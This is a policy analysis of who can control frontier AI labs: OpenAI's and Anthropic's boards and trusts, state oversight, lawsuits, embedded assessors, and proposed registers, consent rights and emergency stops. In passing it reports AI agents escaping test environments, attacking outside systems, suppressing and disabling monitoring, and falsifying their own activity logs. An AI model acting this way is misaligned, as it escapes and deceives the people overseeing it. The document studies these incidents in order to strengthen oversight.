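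Christiano does not regard his appointment to the OpenAI board as an endorsement. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His subjective estimate of that risk is 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He also thinks outsiders should judge AI developers by their verifiable behaviour and results.

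His expertise makes the committee more likely to ask the right questions, but he also has a government job as a technical adviser on AI standards, so the shortage of time remains. OpenAI has since brought in outside assessors, whom it announced on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their findings could give the committee information that does not come only from executives.

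### What Anthropic's trustees are told

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no approval right like the committee's, so it cannot order anyone to withhold a model or stop a training run. Its trustees' knowledge matters mainly because it affects whom they appoint and what advice they give.

Before its listing, Anthropic had to notify the trust of certain model transfers. Such notice is useful before a planned deal, but the trust would not learn from it that agents had escaped from a test, because an escape is unplanned.

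Anthropic has also promised to share safety information. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it assesses and limits dangerous capabilities. Under the October 2024 version, if the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decided to go ahead with a model that might have reached a new level of danger, they would first send their decision and the supporting reports to the board and the trust. The trustees would see the evidence before the model's release, but the decision did not need their approval.

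That promise is weaker than OpenAI's agreement with California. Anthropic's board can change the policy after consulting the trust, and the company has revised it several times since 2024. OpenAI, however, can't end the California memorandum without the attorney general's written consent. But the 2024 policy gave the trustees better information than paragraph 10 guarantees Kolter. It specified the safety reports they would receive, while Kolter is entitled only to what OpenAI's executives choose to give the company's board.

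The trustees may also be able to demand documents. The trust owns one share of Anthropic, and Delaware law lets any stockholder inspect certain company records for a proper purpose. Delaware narrowed this right in 2025, and it now mostly covers formal documents such as board minutes and materials given to directors. As a stockholder of OpenAI Group, the OpenAI Foundation has the same right. Neither body could normally use it to obtain records of what agents had done on a cluster, and a disputed request could take months in court.

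Directors have a broader right than trustees to examine a company's records, so the trustees' best source of information is probably the directors they elect. Those directors can question engineers, read incident reports and ask for figures on compute use. But they must also protect the company's confidential information, which may limit what they can tell the trustees.

Such information would also be useful at Anthropic, which disclosed on 30 July 2026 that its models had gained access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Not For Private Gain attributes this to a mistake that left the models outside an isolated environment, and considers OpenAI's incident more serious. If Anthropic's trustees had learned of the mistake during a test, they could have called the chief executive or the directors they had elected, but they could not have ordered the company to stop the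 test.

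## Who can make a board use its powers

A board may choose not to use its power to halt a release or dismiss a director. In an ordinary company, stockholders can sue directors who neglect their duties. A nonprofit has no stockholders, and the people it serves usually cannot sue because they lack standing, which is a direct enough stake in a claim for a court to hear it. Someone who benefits from OpenAI's mission only as part of "all of humanity" has no such stake. So the power to sue falls mainly to state attorneys general. Some states also let a director sue the rest of the board, which at OpenAI would mean a director such as Kolter or Christiano suing colleagues.

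Even a plaintiff with standing can't easily make a board act. Courts will stop directors who enrich themselves or break a binding promise, but they rarely order directors to use a discretionary power. If the Safety and Security Committee reviewed a risky model and let the company release it, a judge would mainly ask whether the committee's members had informed themselves and acted in good faith, and probably not whether their decision was right.

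### What OpenAI owes the attorneys general

The California Attorney General's memorandum gives the state several ways to watch OpenAI and a court in which to enforce the agreement.

| Paragraph | What it provides | Main limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | OpenAI Group must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | It does not specify what the report must cover |
| 18 | Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company staff every quarter | The meetings are private |
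| 19 | The Foundation must give 21 days' written notice before it consents to certain changes | The attorney general gets a warning, not a veto |
| 20 | The attorney general may hire experts to review those changes at the Foundation's expense | It does not pay for experts on anything else |
| 24 | The San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes | The memorandum sets no penalties |

Notice under paragraph 19 counts as filed only if it includes all material facts, so OpenAI cannot start the 21-day period with a vague letter. If the attorney general objects to the change, he has to persuade OpenAI to drop it or ask a court to stop it. The Delaware Department of Justice also secured advance notice of significant changes in corporate governance.

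Paragraph 19 covers changes to control, the mission, the Class N rights and the location of the headquarters, but not models or compute. OpenAI would therefore have to warn the state before moving its head office to Texas, but not before sending a copy of its best model there. As long as control, the mission and the Class N rights stayed the same, OpenAI could sell a model without notice. It would also not have to give notice before it:

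- licensed a model to a partner, even exclusively;
- published a model's weights;
- signed a compute contract of any size, or let a competitor use its spare capacity.

The changes to Microsoft's licence in April 2026 and the $100 billion expansion of the Amazon contract both appear to fall outside the list. The attorney general can ask about such deals at the quarterly meetings and can demand documents when he investigates, but he has to know about the deals first. The memorandum separately requires advance notice of any material change to the authority of the Safety and Security Committee, the one body that can halt a release.

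### The first annual report

The memorandum requires OpenAI to report on its mission "at least annually". The recapitalisation closed on 28 October 2025, so the first report was due by about the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance in September, and it does not appear to have done so by early December. OpenAI might argue that "at least annually" gives it until the end of 2026. The delay would be minor, but the report is the only regular account of the company's conduct that the memorandum guarantees to the public.

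The company writes the report, although the Foundation is supposed to oversee the company. The company could fill the report with scientific discoveries and charitable grants without explaining how the Foundation has used its powers. Not For Private Gain wants the company to disclose when the Safety and Security Committee delayed models, what staff and money the committee has, and whether the company told the committee about earlier escapes from test environments. It also asks whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyers, which would matter in any dispute with the company.

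### California's inquiry and lawsuit

In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident. At the end of that month he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). According to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, he wanted more details about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose.

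OpenAI's senior staff were already supposed to be available to Bonta's office every quarter and to provide timely information about the company's operations. Nobody outside OpenAI and Bonta's office knows what they discussed or whether every meeting took place. The subpoena suggests Bonta did not think voluntary answers were enough, although investigators also use subpoenas to secure evidence for a lawsuit.

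Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The complaint accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky practices. He is also seeking civil penalties (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack*).

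Besides the July attack, the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It pointed to its published reports on the incident and its stronger safeguards, and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. Other developers' models also broke into outside systems in 2026, which gives OpenAI's first point some force, but that would not excuse OpenAI if Bonta can prove it made misleading statements.

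News reports describe two legal grounds, public nuisance and unfair competition. Neither depends on the memorandum or the Foundation's duties, and Bonta could bring the same claims against a company that no charity controls. A court order could still make OpenAI adopt safeguards that its boards did not demand. But if the court ordered OpenAI to pay a large sum, the Foundation would bear part of the cost as a major stockholder, even though the state is supposed to protect the Foundation's assets.

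Other authorities are investigating. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, the Federal Trade Commission demanded documents from both OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an inquiry, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before OpenAI lists its shares. These bodies can protect consumers and investors, but it is not their job to make sure the Foundation uses its powers over OpenAI Group.

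### How much leverage the states kept

In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions he had secured would ensure that OpenAI used charitable assets for their intended purpose. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thought the outcome was better than he had expected. He told the newsletter Obsolete that the Foundation's directors still owe a duty to the mission even when they sit on both boards, which gives the attorneys general a continuing way to enforce it.

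One condition in the memorandum supports this view. Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalisation provided that OpenAI had not left out any material facts. If it had, he could argue that his promise no longer binds him. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that in May 2026 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, asked him to investigate the Cerebras contract and whether OpenAI had withheld details from his office. The contract came after the memorandum, so OpenAI could not have disclosed it in its final form, but early negotiations or the leaders' stakes in Cerebras might have been relevant. The coalition could not compel the documents itself, though it could ask Bonta to do so.

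The opposing view is that the attorneys general gave up their best opportunity when they chose not to block the restructuring. Obsolete argues that they could have blocked it and that their reasons for not doing so were more political than legal. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI executives were discussing a move out of California if they did not get their way, although Altman later wrote that he had promised Bonta not to threaten to leave. Both attorneys general are elected, and OpenAI brings jobs and tax revenue to California. Their successors may also care less about the agreement.

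Before October 2025, an attorney general only had to stop OpenAI's proposed restructuring. To undo it now, a court would have to disturb the rights of Microsoft, employees and many other investors, and a stock market listing would add thousands more shareholders. The state could more realistically ask a judge to enforce a particular promise. That is easier when the promise is specific, such as the one to publish a report, than when OpenAI can dispute what a term like "safety and security" means.

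Critics wanted the nonprofit to be more clearly separated from the company. According to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, EyesOnOpenAI had urged Bonta to follow the precedent of Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. A similar settlement at OpenAI would have removed the conflicts of interest on the Foundation's board, but a new foundation given only money and shares would have had no power to appoint the company's directors or halt a release.

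The attorneys general are still well placed to stop OpenAI from removing the Foundation's control of the company, because they would hear of the plan three weeks in advance and could point to a clear promise. They have much less influence over how the Foundation uses that control. Bonta's lawsuit shows that California is willing to confront OpenAI, but he has not publicly asked a court to enforce the memorandum or to find that the Foundation's directors neglected their duties.

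### Donors and Musk's lawsuit

Donors usually cannot sue a charity over how it uses a gift, unless they reserved that right or can show that the charity held the gift for a specific purpose. Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by diverting a charity's assets to a for-profit business. He sought $134 billion, Altman's removal and the reversal of OpenAI's conversion.

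Musk also lacked the state's support, since Bonta's office declined to join his lawsuit in 2025. After both attorneys general accepted the recapitalisation, his lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said they could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). That argument remains open under the memorandum, whose terms do not determine anyone's rights in other litigation. OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk's donations had been unconditional and that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

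On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Musk had sued too late. The finding was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day and dismissed the case (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026).

The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about the time limit for suing, so the verdict did not settle whether anyone had diverted charitable assets. Musk was therefore wrong to write afterwards that the only open question was when the theft took place, and OpenAI cannot treat the verdict as a finding that it behaved properly. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Even if he won on the time limit, he would still have to prove his claims.

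The case shows how hard it is for a donor to protect a charity that changes in stages. OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019, Microsoft's rights grew over several years, and the recapitalisation came in 2025. A donor may have little evidence of harm at the first step and may have missed the deadline to sue by the last. California's attorney general has more time, because state law generally gives him ten years to sue over charitable assets. His agreement not to object to the recapitalisation would complicate a claim about that deal, but not necessarily one about earlier events.

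Donors to smaller nonprofits can protect themselves by putting conditions in a written grant agreement. For example, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia could hold the Allen Institute for AI to the terms of their awards. But a funder can enforce only the terms it negotiated, and these may concern its own project more than the nonprofit's wider mission.

### Stockholders of a public benefit corporation

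OpenAI Group and Anthropic have stockholders, and Delaware law lets some of them sue if the directors fail to balance profit against the public benefit. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2 percent of the company's shares when they sue. If the shares trade on a national exchange, the minimum is 2 percent or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. People who benefit from the company's mission, or are harmed by its neglect, cannot sue under this rule unless they own enough stock.

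Far more investors can therefore qualify when a company's shares are listed. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) put OpenAI's value at $852 billion in June, so 2 percent of its shares would be worth about $17 billion. The Foundation, Microsoft and perhaps a few other investors each own that much. Anthropic is already listed, and at its offering price of $83, about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million, would have been enough. A charity, a wealthy employee or a group of concerned investors could afford that.

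The OpenAI Foundation easily meets the shareholding requirement for suing directors today, but it could lose the right to sue if it sold its ordinary shares. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust probably cannot meet the requirement, because it holds one share with no claim on profits. Both mission bodies can replace directors, which is quicker than suing them, so the right to sue matters most if a mission body fails to act and another stockholder wants to step in.

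A stockholder who sues could still lose, because under Delaware law directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors who read the safety reports and then released a risky model would nearly always pass this test. OpenAI has a stricter rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues. A stockholder might use that rule to challenge a release made for commercial reasons, but would need evidence of the directors' real reasons.

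Few stockholders have a financial reason to sue to protect the mission. If a lawsuit delayed a profitable model, the plaintiff's own shares would probably fall in value. Lawyers in stockholder cases often take their fees from the money they recover, and this kind of suit may recover none. An investor could use the balancing duty against the mission, by arguing that the directors had held back a model without giving enough weight to profit. Suits over the balancing duty have been very rare since Delaware created the PBC in 2013.

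Some shareholders may care more about the mission than the share price. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of their equity, and some employees joined because of the company's stated purpose. But the founders run the company and would be suing over their own decisions, and employees who sued would be risking their careers. An outside charity that bought $2 million of stock in order to sue is a more likely plaintiff. Investors who lose money after a safety failure are even more likely to sue, but they would probably claim that the company had misled them about the risks. Such a suit could make a company more careful about its promises without making it safer.

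Anthropic's trustees are even harder for outsiders to hold to account. Because the trust is not a charity, no attorney general supervises it as Bonta and Jennings supervise the OpenAI Foundation. Only the company and large enough groups of long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement, so no member of the public could have made the trustees fill the board seat they left empty in 2026.

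### xAI and the durability of the form

Stockholders can sue over the balancing duty only while the company remains a benefit corporation, and a company can give up that status. Musk founded xAI as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing state records, that xAI had dropped the status by May 2024. xAI had not publicly announced the change.

The xAI case is a warning against relying on the legal form alone. No nonprofit or trust had to approve the change, and the founder dominated the company. Nevada's rules differ from Delaware's, but Delaware has also made it easier for a company to stop being a PBC. Until 2020, a Delaware company generally needed a two-thirds vote of its stockholders to do so. It now needs only board approval and an ordinary majority of stockholders, unless its charter requires more.

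OpenAI Group would find it much harder than xAI did to drop its mission, because the OpenAI Foundation would first have to consent and give California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, 21 days' notice. Bonta could use that time to go to court.

At Anthropic, the board would first have to propose dropping the status, so the four directors whom the trust elects could block it. If they agreed, the founders' 50.1 percent would be enough for an ordinary majority of the general vote. As a listed company, Anthropic would have to tell its stockholders before the vote, so it could not drop the status as quietly as xAI did. However, it has no known duty to notify an attorney general in advance.

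## What effective oversight would require

Contracts, better information and technical controls could close many of the gaps in these boards' power. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful standard for judging such measures. It defines control as identifiable people's ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop or limit the action while that can still change the outcome. Those people must also answer for failing to act. A veto would not meet this standard if the directors heard about the deal only after it was signed, and neither would an outside review that cannot stop anything.

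The table shows how far each mechanism has progressed. Ideas labelled "Inference" are based on gaps in OpenAI's and Anthropic's arrangements rather than on a published proposal.

| Mechanism | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Consent rights over licences, weight transfers and compute contracts | Venture investors use similar rights. Giving them to a mission body is an inference. |
| Power to suspend a partner's copy or freeze a cluster | Developers can already cut off customers on their own servers. The rest is an inference. |
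| Approval of insider deals by directors with no stake | Delaware law encourages it. Requiring it is an inference. |
| Register of models, copies, licences and compute | Inference. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register of decisions. |
| Staff and lawyers who answer to the mission body | Not For Private Gain has pressed OpenAI on both. |
| Outside assessors inside the company | In use at OpenAI. Having the mission body hire them is an inference. |
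| Two people's approval for access to weights | In use at Anthropic. Giving the mission body one of the approvals is an inference. |
| Separate authority over large training runs | Proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues. |

### Consent and suspension

The OpenAI Foundation's consent rights cover a sale of material assets, but not a compute purchase and probably not an ordinary licence. Investors in start-ups often get wider rights. Under a template agreement from the National Venture Capital Association, a company needs the approval of a director chosen by the investors for steps such as licensing important technology outside the ordinary course of business and entering strategic partnerships above an agreed sum.

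A mission body could borrow this drafting. For example, a company might need its written approval to:

- give anyone outside the company the weights of a model above a set capability level, at any price;
- publish such weights for anyone to download;
- grant or amend a licence worth more than $1 billion;
- commit more than $10 billion to one compute supplier, counting related contracts together.

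The first two items have no money threshold because a cheap model can still be dangerous. Counting related contracts together stops managers from splitting a large purchase into small ones. At these thresholds, the list would have covered OpenAI's $100 billion expansion of its Amazon contract, its Cerebras contract and probably the April 2026 change to Microsoft's licence.

The main practical drawback of requiring the mission body to approve deals is delay, which a deadline for its answer would limit. The strongest objection is that the people reviewing the deals may not be independent of the company. Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors would be reviewing deals they had already considered as company directors. The requirement would be a stronger check if approval also needed the votes of the directors who sit only on the Foundation's board.

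A licence could require the partner to stop running a named model when the mission body gives notice, and to confirm that no copy is still running. This would help with a danger that appears a year after signing, which prior consent does not address.

A clause about clusters would require the cloud company to freeze a cluster on the mission body's instruction, much as a bank acts on the instruction of an authorised signatory. A company can normally stop using rented machines whenever it likes, as long as it keeps paying, so the clause would matter only if managers refused to stop or had lost control of what was running.

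Rosenbacke and colleagues list rules for an outside supervisor's power to stop work, and most of them would suit these clauses too. The contract should state what evidence a stop requires and how long the stop lasts. An emergency stop should be short and open to a fast appeal, and only an independent body should be able to extend it.

A partner would pay less for a licence that someone else could interrupt. It could object that its customers, perhaps including hospitals, would suffer if they suddenly lost access to a model. Letting the partner switch to an older model would reduce that harm. If the partner refused to stop, the company would still have to go to court.

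### Deals with insiders

Delaware law protects a deal in which a director or officer has a personal interest if informed directors without such an interest approve it in good faith. If most of the board has an interest, a committee of at least two directors without one must review the deal. The law encourages this approval but doesn't require it, since a company can skip it and argue in court that the price was fair.

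Federal tax rules for public charities give an idea of what a careful review involves. They presume that a charity paid an insider a fair price if people without a conflict of interest approved the payment, compared it with similar deals and recorded their reasons at the time. OpenAI could follow the same steps for contracts such as the one with Cerebras and assign the review to Foundation directors who own no part of the supplier.

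This would require little beyond the directors' time and an adviser's fee. But the directors who know most about an AI supplier have often invested in it, so excluding them from the vote could leave the decision to those who understand chips least. The remaining directors could still question their conflicted colleagues before voting.

### A register, and people to read it

The mission body also needs to know what the company has. For every important model and cluster, a register could record the answers to the five questions about title, decisions, copying, knowledge and stopping. For a model, it would list where each copy is, who can run it, which licences cover it and who can switch it off. For compute, it would list suppliers, minimum payments, exit terms and current uses.

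Anthropic's prospectus already contains much of the information on compute, so a company can compile it when the law requires. A list of model copies would have helped OpenAI in July 2026, when its staff overlooked a running version of the models they were shutting down.

Agents need entries too, because they can keep working after everyone has forgotten why they were started. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving each agent a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. OpenAI's agents had falsified their own activity logs, and Rosenbacke and colleagues also want the monitoring system, not the agent, to record what the agent did.

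Keeping a complete list of copies of a model's weights would mostly take engineers' time, since a company that wants to protect its weights has to know where they are anyway. But the list would also help a thief, so few people should see it. It could be wrong if managers filled it in by hand. Automatic entries and occasional checks by someone outside management would make it more reliable.

Someone has to make those checks and explain the results to part-time directors. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to publish specific figures for the Safety and Security Committee's resources so that outsiders can track them. The Foundation also needs its own lawyers, because the company's lawyers are badly placed to advise it on overruling the company.

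The Foundation can afford an office of 20 specialists. At $1 million each, they would cost $20 million a year, about 0.01% of its equity stake, which Not For Private Gain values at close to $200 billion. A more serious objection than cost is that the specialists would probably come from the company or hope to work there later. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore suggest a waiting period before anyone moves between a supervisor's team and the laboratory it supervises.

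### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside researchers used to test AI models mainly when they were nearly ready for release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, thinks this is too late. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and testing the model alone will not reveal these risks.

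In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. On 12 September, Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI, which announced a pilot with four organisations on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Published terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, and two public reports |
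| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, and one public report |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. This is the most important term for board control. If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can take the dispute to executives and then to the committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the committee should receive findings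 that the public will not see.

The arrangement with Transluce gives the committee information that doesn't depend on executives' summaries. However, OpenAI still controls much of what Transluce can see. It approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on each request for more access. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused.

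Apollo Research has similar rights to explain the limits on its work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

These terms are better than those of some earlier evaluations. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the write-up. In principles issued in September, OpenAI still asks assessors to allow time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that is only embarrassing.

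Critics mainly object to how little the assessors can see. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. This rule could discourage people with the most worrying information from coming forward, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers.

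OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. But by early December, Apollo had complained that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

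Mowshowitz welcomes the pilot, which he says nobody forced on OpenAI, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's promise. Both judgments seem right. Transluce agrees that its access is not "employee-level", although it and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

The committee can stop a release, but it has no known staff inside OpenAI, and the assessors who can see some of what happens there have no power to stop it. The Foundation could link the assessors' access to the committee's authority by choosing and paying assessors itself and letting the committee set their questions. OpenAI could reasonably object that every additional outsider increases the risk of a leak, but it could screen assessors for security without deciding what they investigate.

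### "Who Can Say No?"

Rosenbacke and colleagues see embedded evaluators as a good step but want to replace them with supervisors. Their model is banking supervision. A bank supervisor does not rely on the bank's goodwill for its income, and it can move from questions to warnings to orders and, as a last resort, block a product or a dividend. The researchers propose a team in each AI laboratory, paid from a fund that all participating laboratories contribute to. The team could stop a large training run, the release of a highly capable model or the use of agents outside an isolated environment.

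Effective oversight would require a contract and eventually a law. The first proposed step is for laboratories to publish more about how they make decisions, starting with a governance map, a decision register and two numbers. Each laboratory could do this alone and without slowing down.

The governance map would list who holds each important power, who can override that person and which body must hear about an override. OpenAI's map might show who can start a training run, whether the Safety and Security Committee can stop it and whether the company's directors can overrule the committee. It would settle several questions that the California memorandum leaves open.

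The decision register would contain an entry for each consequential decision, written before anyone acted on it. The entry would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the proposal, who decided and whether the company could still reverse course. Someone would later add the outcome. The supervisor would read the full entries, while the public would see a summary that named the decision's owner but not the challengers, so that junior staff could object safely.

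Overseers would need to compare how long a new generation of models took to build with how long an independent team took to complete a review with a scope fixed in advance. A separate body, independent of both the team and the laboratory, would define a complete review. Suppose one generation takes 150 days to build and 60 to check, and the next takes 75 to build and 90 to check. If the laboratory starts training a third as soon as the second is ready, it will be building on a model that nobody has finished examining. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". They want each laboratory to announce which reviews it must finish before its next major step.

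A long review can be poor, so the numbers do not measure safety. A company could also improve them by starting to count building time late or by narrowing the review. The paper accepts both points and recommends that the supervisor record the times, but the company would have to record its own until a supervisor exists.

They also set a standard for any claim that someone can say no. The claim should include a named person, a date, a number, and either a stop that someone has used or tested or an admission that nobody has done so. OpenAI could come close to meeting this standard for model releases. Zico Kolter chairs the committee, its authority dates from September 2024, and he has testified to two formal requests for delay. OpenAI has published nothing comparable for training runs.

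The case for the scheme rests mostly on analogy. The paper lists 50 older safeguards, including referees, auditors and quarantine, but acknowledges that they illustrate its principles and do not prove that the safeguards would work for AI. Three of its four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions. One of the paper's examples shows the limits of formal powers. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never its strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023.

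A register could also make people too cautious. If a record exposes individuals to blame, they may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing very sick patients. The proposed remedy is to judge whether a decision was careful given what people knew at the time, rather than whether it turned out well.

### Guarding weights and approving training

The best-known work on protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024. It describes 38 ways to attack a developer and five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand attacks by the most capable states. It recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access.

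Developers have adopted parts of this approach. In May 2025, Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for its most capable model at the time. One requires two people to authorise access to weights. Others limit how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that a very large file takes a long time to steal. But in December 2026, EconoTimes relayed a Financial Times report that the systems of both Anthropic and OpenAI were highly vulnerable to state hackers.

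RAND's main concern was theft, but a mission body could use the same controls to stop the company's own managers from sending a model out without permission. Someone who answers to the mission body would then give one of the two approvals needed to move weights outside the company. Logs of every access would go to a system that neither the engineers nor the company's AI agents could alter.

A company copies its model onto many servers so that customers can use it, so the mission body should approve each new destination rather than each copy. It should also leave the company free to move weights between its own secure systems, since the company might have to move them within minutes if one data centre is attacked. The best objection to requiring approval is that a second approver gives hackers another person to target, so that person should not be able to move the weights alone.

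Training runs above a set amount of compute should also need approval from someone outside the research organisation before they start, because the people who want a run to go ahead are poorly placed to decide whether it should. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead leaves the main decision to the company's leaders, who accept or reject safeguards recommended by an internal advisory group, while the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions.

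Such an approver would not have to stop all work. In August 2026, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while smaller ones continued. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic has postponed its next major pretraining run until at least January 2027 and will wait 14 days before using newly trained frontier models for research. But the companies set these policies themselves, and none of the policies gives a mission body a vote.

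A limit based on training compute would also miss some risks. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly from Google DeepMind, describes how a model can become more capable after training if it gets more compute while running, better software tools or access to restricted data. For example, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. The approver would therefore also need to review large increases in the compute available to a finished model, and important new tools such as internet access.

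### A second cloud provider

Suppose a company keeps its best model on one provider's servers and wants to put a copy on a second provider's servers. The contract is worth $30 billion over six years and lets the new provider sell the model to its own customers. A foundation appoints the company's directors, some of whom also sit on the foundation's own board.

Without the mechanisms above, executives negotiate for two months before presenting the deal to the company's directors. The foundation has no right to formal notice, so any of its members who don't also sit on the company's board may learn of the deal from the press. The foundation doesn't vote, because the contract is a licence and a purchase, not a sale. The company's directors approve it, and engineers copy the weights to the new provider in an afternoon.

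Eight months later, researchers find that the model can be used to break into hospital networks. The foundation's safety committee orders a halt, and the company withdraws the model from its own service. The second provider keeps selling it, as the contract allows. The foundation can replace the company's directors, but the new ones can only negotiate with the provider or look for a breach that would justify a lawsuit.

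With the mechanisms in place, the company must give 30 days' notice before signing. The notice includes register entries listing the model, the planned copies, the people who could run them and any director who owns shares in the provider. The foundation's staff and an outside assessor inspect the provider's security and find that the administrators who could copy the weights could also delete the record of doing so.

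One of the foundation's nine directors owns shares in the provider and leaves before the vote. Six of the other eight approve the deal on two conditions. The provider must send its access logs to a separate system and run the model only on protected hardware that needs a new digital key from the company every day. The company's head of security and an officer of the foundation then both authorise the transfer.

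When researchers report the danger, the foundation's officer orders a 30-day emergency stop under the contract. The company stops issuing keys, and the provider's copies stop working within a day. The provider has ten days to appeal. The company owes the provider about $410 million for the 30 days whether or not anyone uses the machines, and also loses the revenue from its best model.

The stop could still fail. The provider might have kept an unprotected copy, or the company's managers might refuse to withhold the keys. The foundation could also have misjudged the danger. Even so, it would have learned of the deal before signing and had a way to stop both copies, though with a month's delay and a contract less attractive to the provider.

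### The case against strong board control

Investors may refuse to fund a company whose decisions someone else can block. OpenAI's $6.6 billion funding round in 2024 already included terms that pushed the company toward a more conventional structure. Investors are used to consent rights, but they usually hold those rights themselves and use them to protect the value of their shares. A mission body might use the same rights to make the company give up a profitable product.

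Anthropic's listing shows that investors will put tens of billions of dollars into a company whose trustees choose most of the directors. Those trustees cannot veto a contract or halt a release, so the listing does not show that investors would accept much stronger powers. A mission body that wants strong powers may have to settle for overseeing a small developer instead of a leading one.

Slow decisions can also set a laboratory back. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a laboratory that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place among the leaders without making the world safer. They therefore want the power to stop training to take effect only once enough laboratories have signed up to it.

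This objection is strong against long halts to training, but much weaker against a register, independent lawyers or reviews of insider deals, which need not slow research. Consent rights fall in between. A contract could treat a compute purchase as approved if the mission body does not respond within three weeks, since the company can renegotiate the purchase later. For a transfer of weights, which the company may never be able to reverse, the contract could treat silence as refusal.

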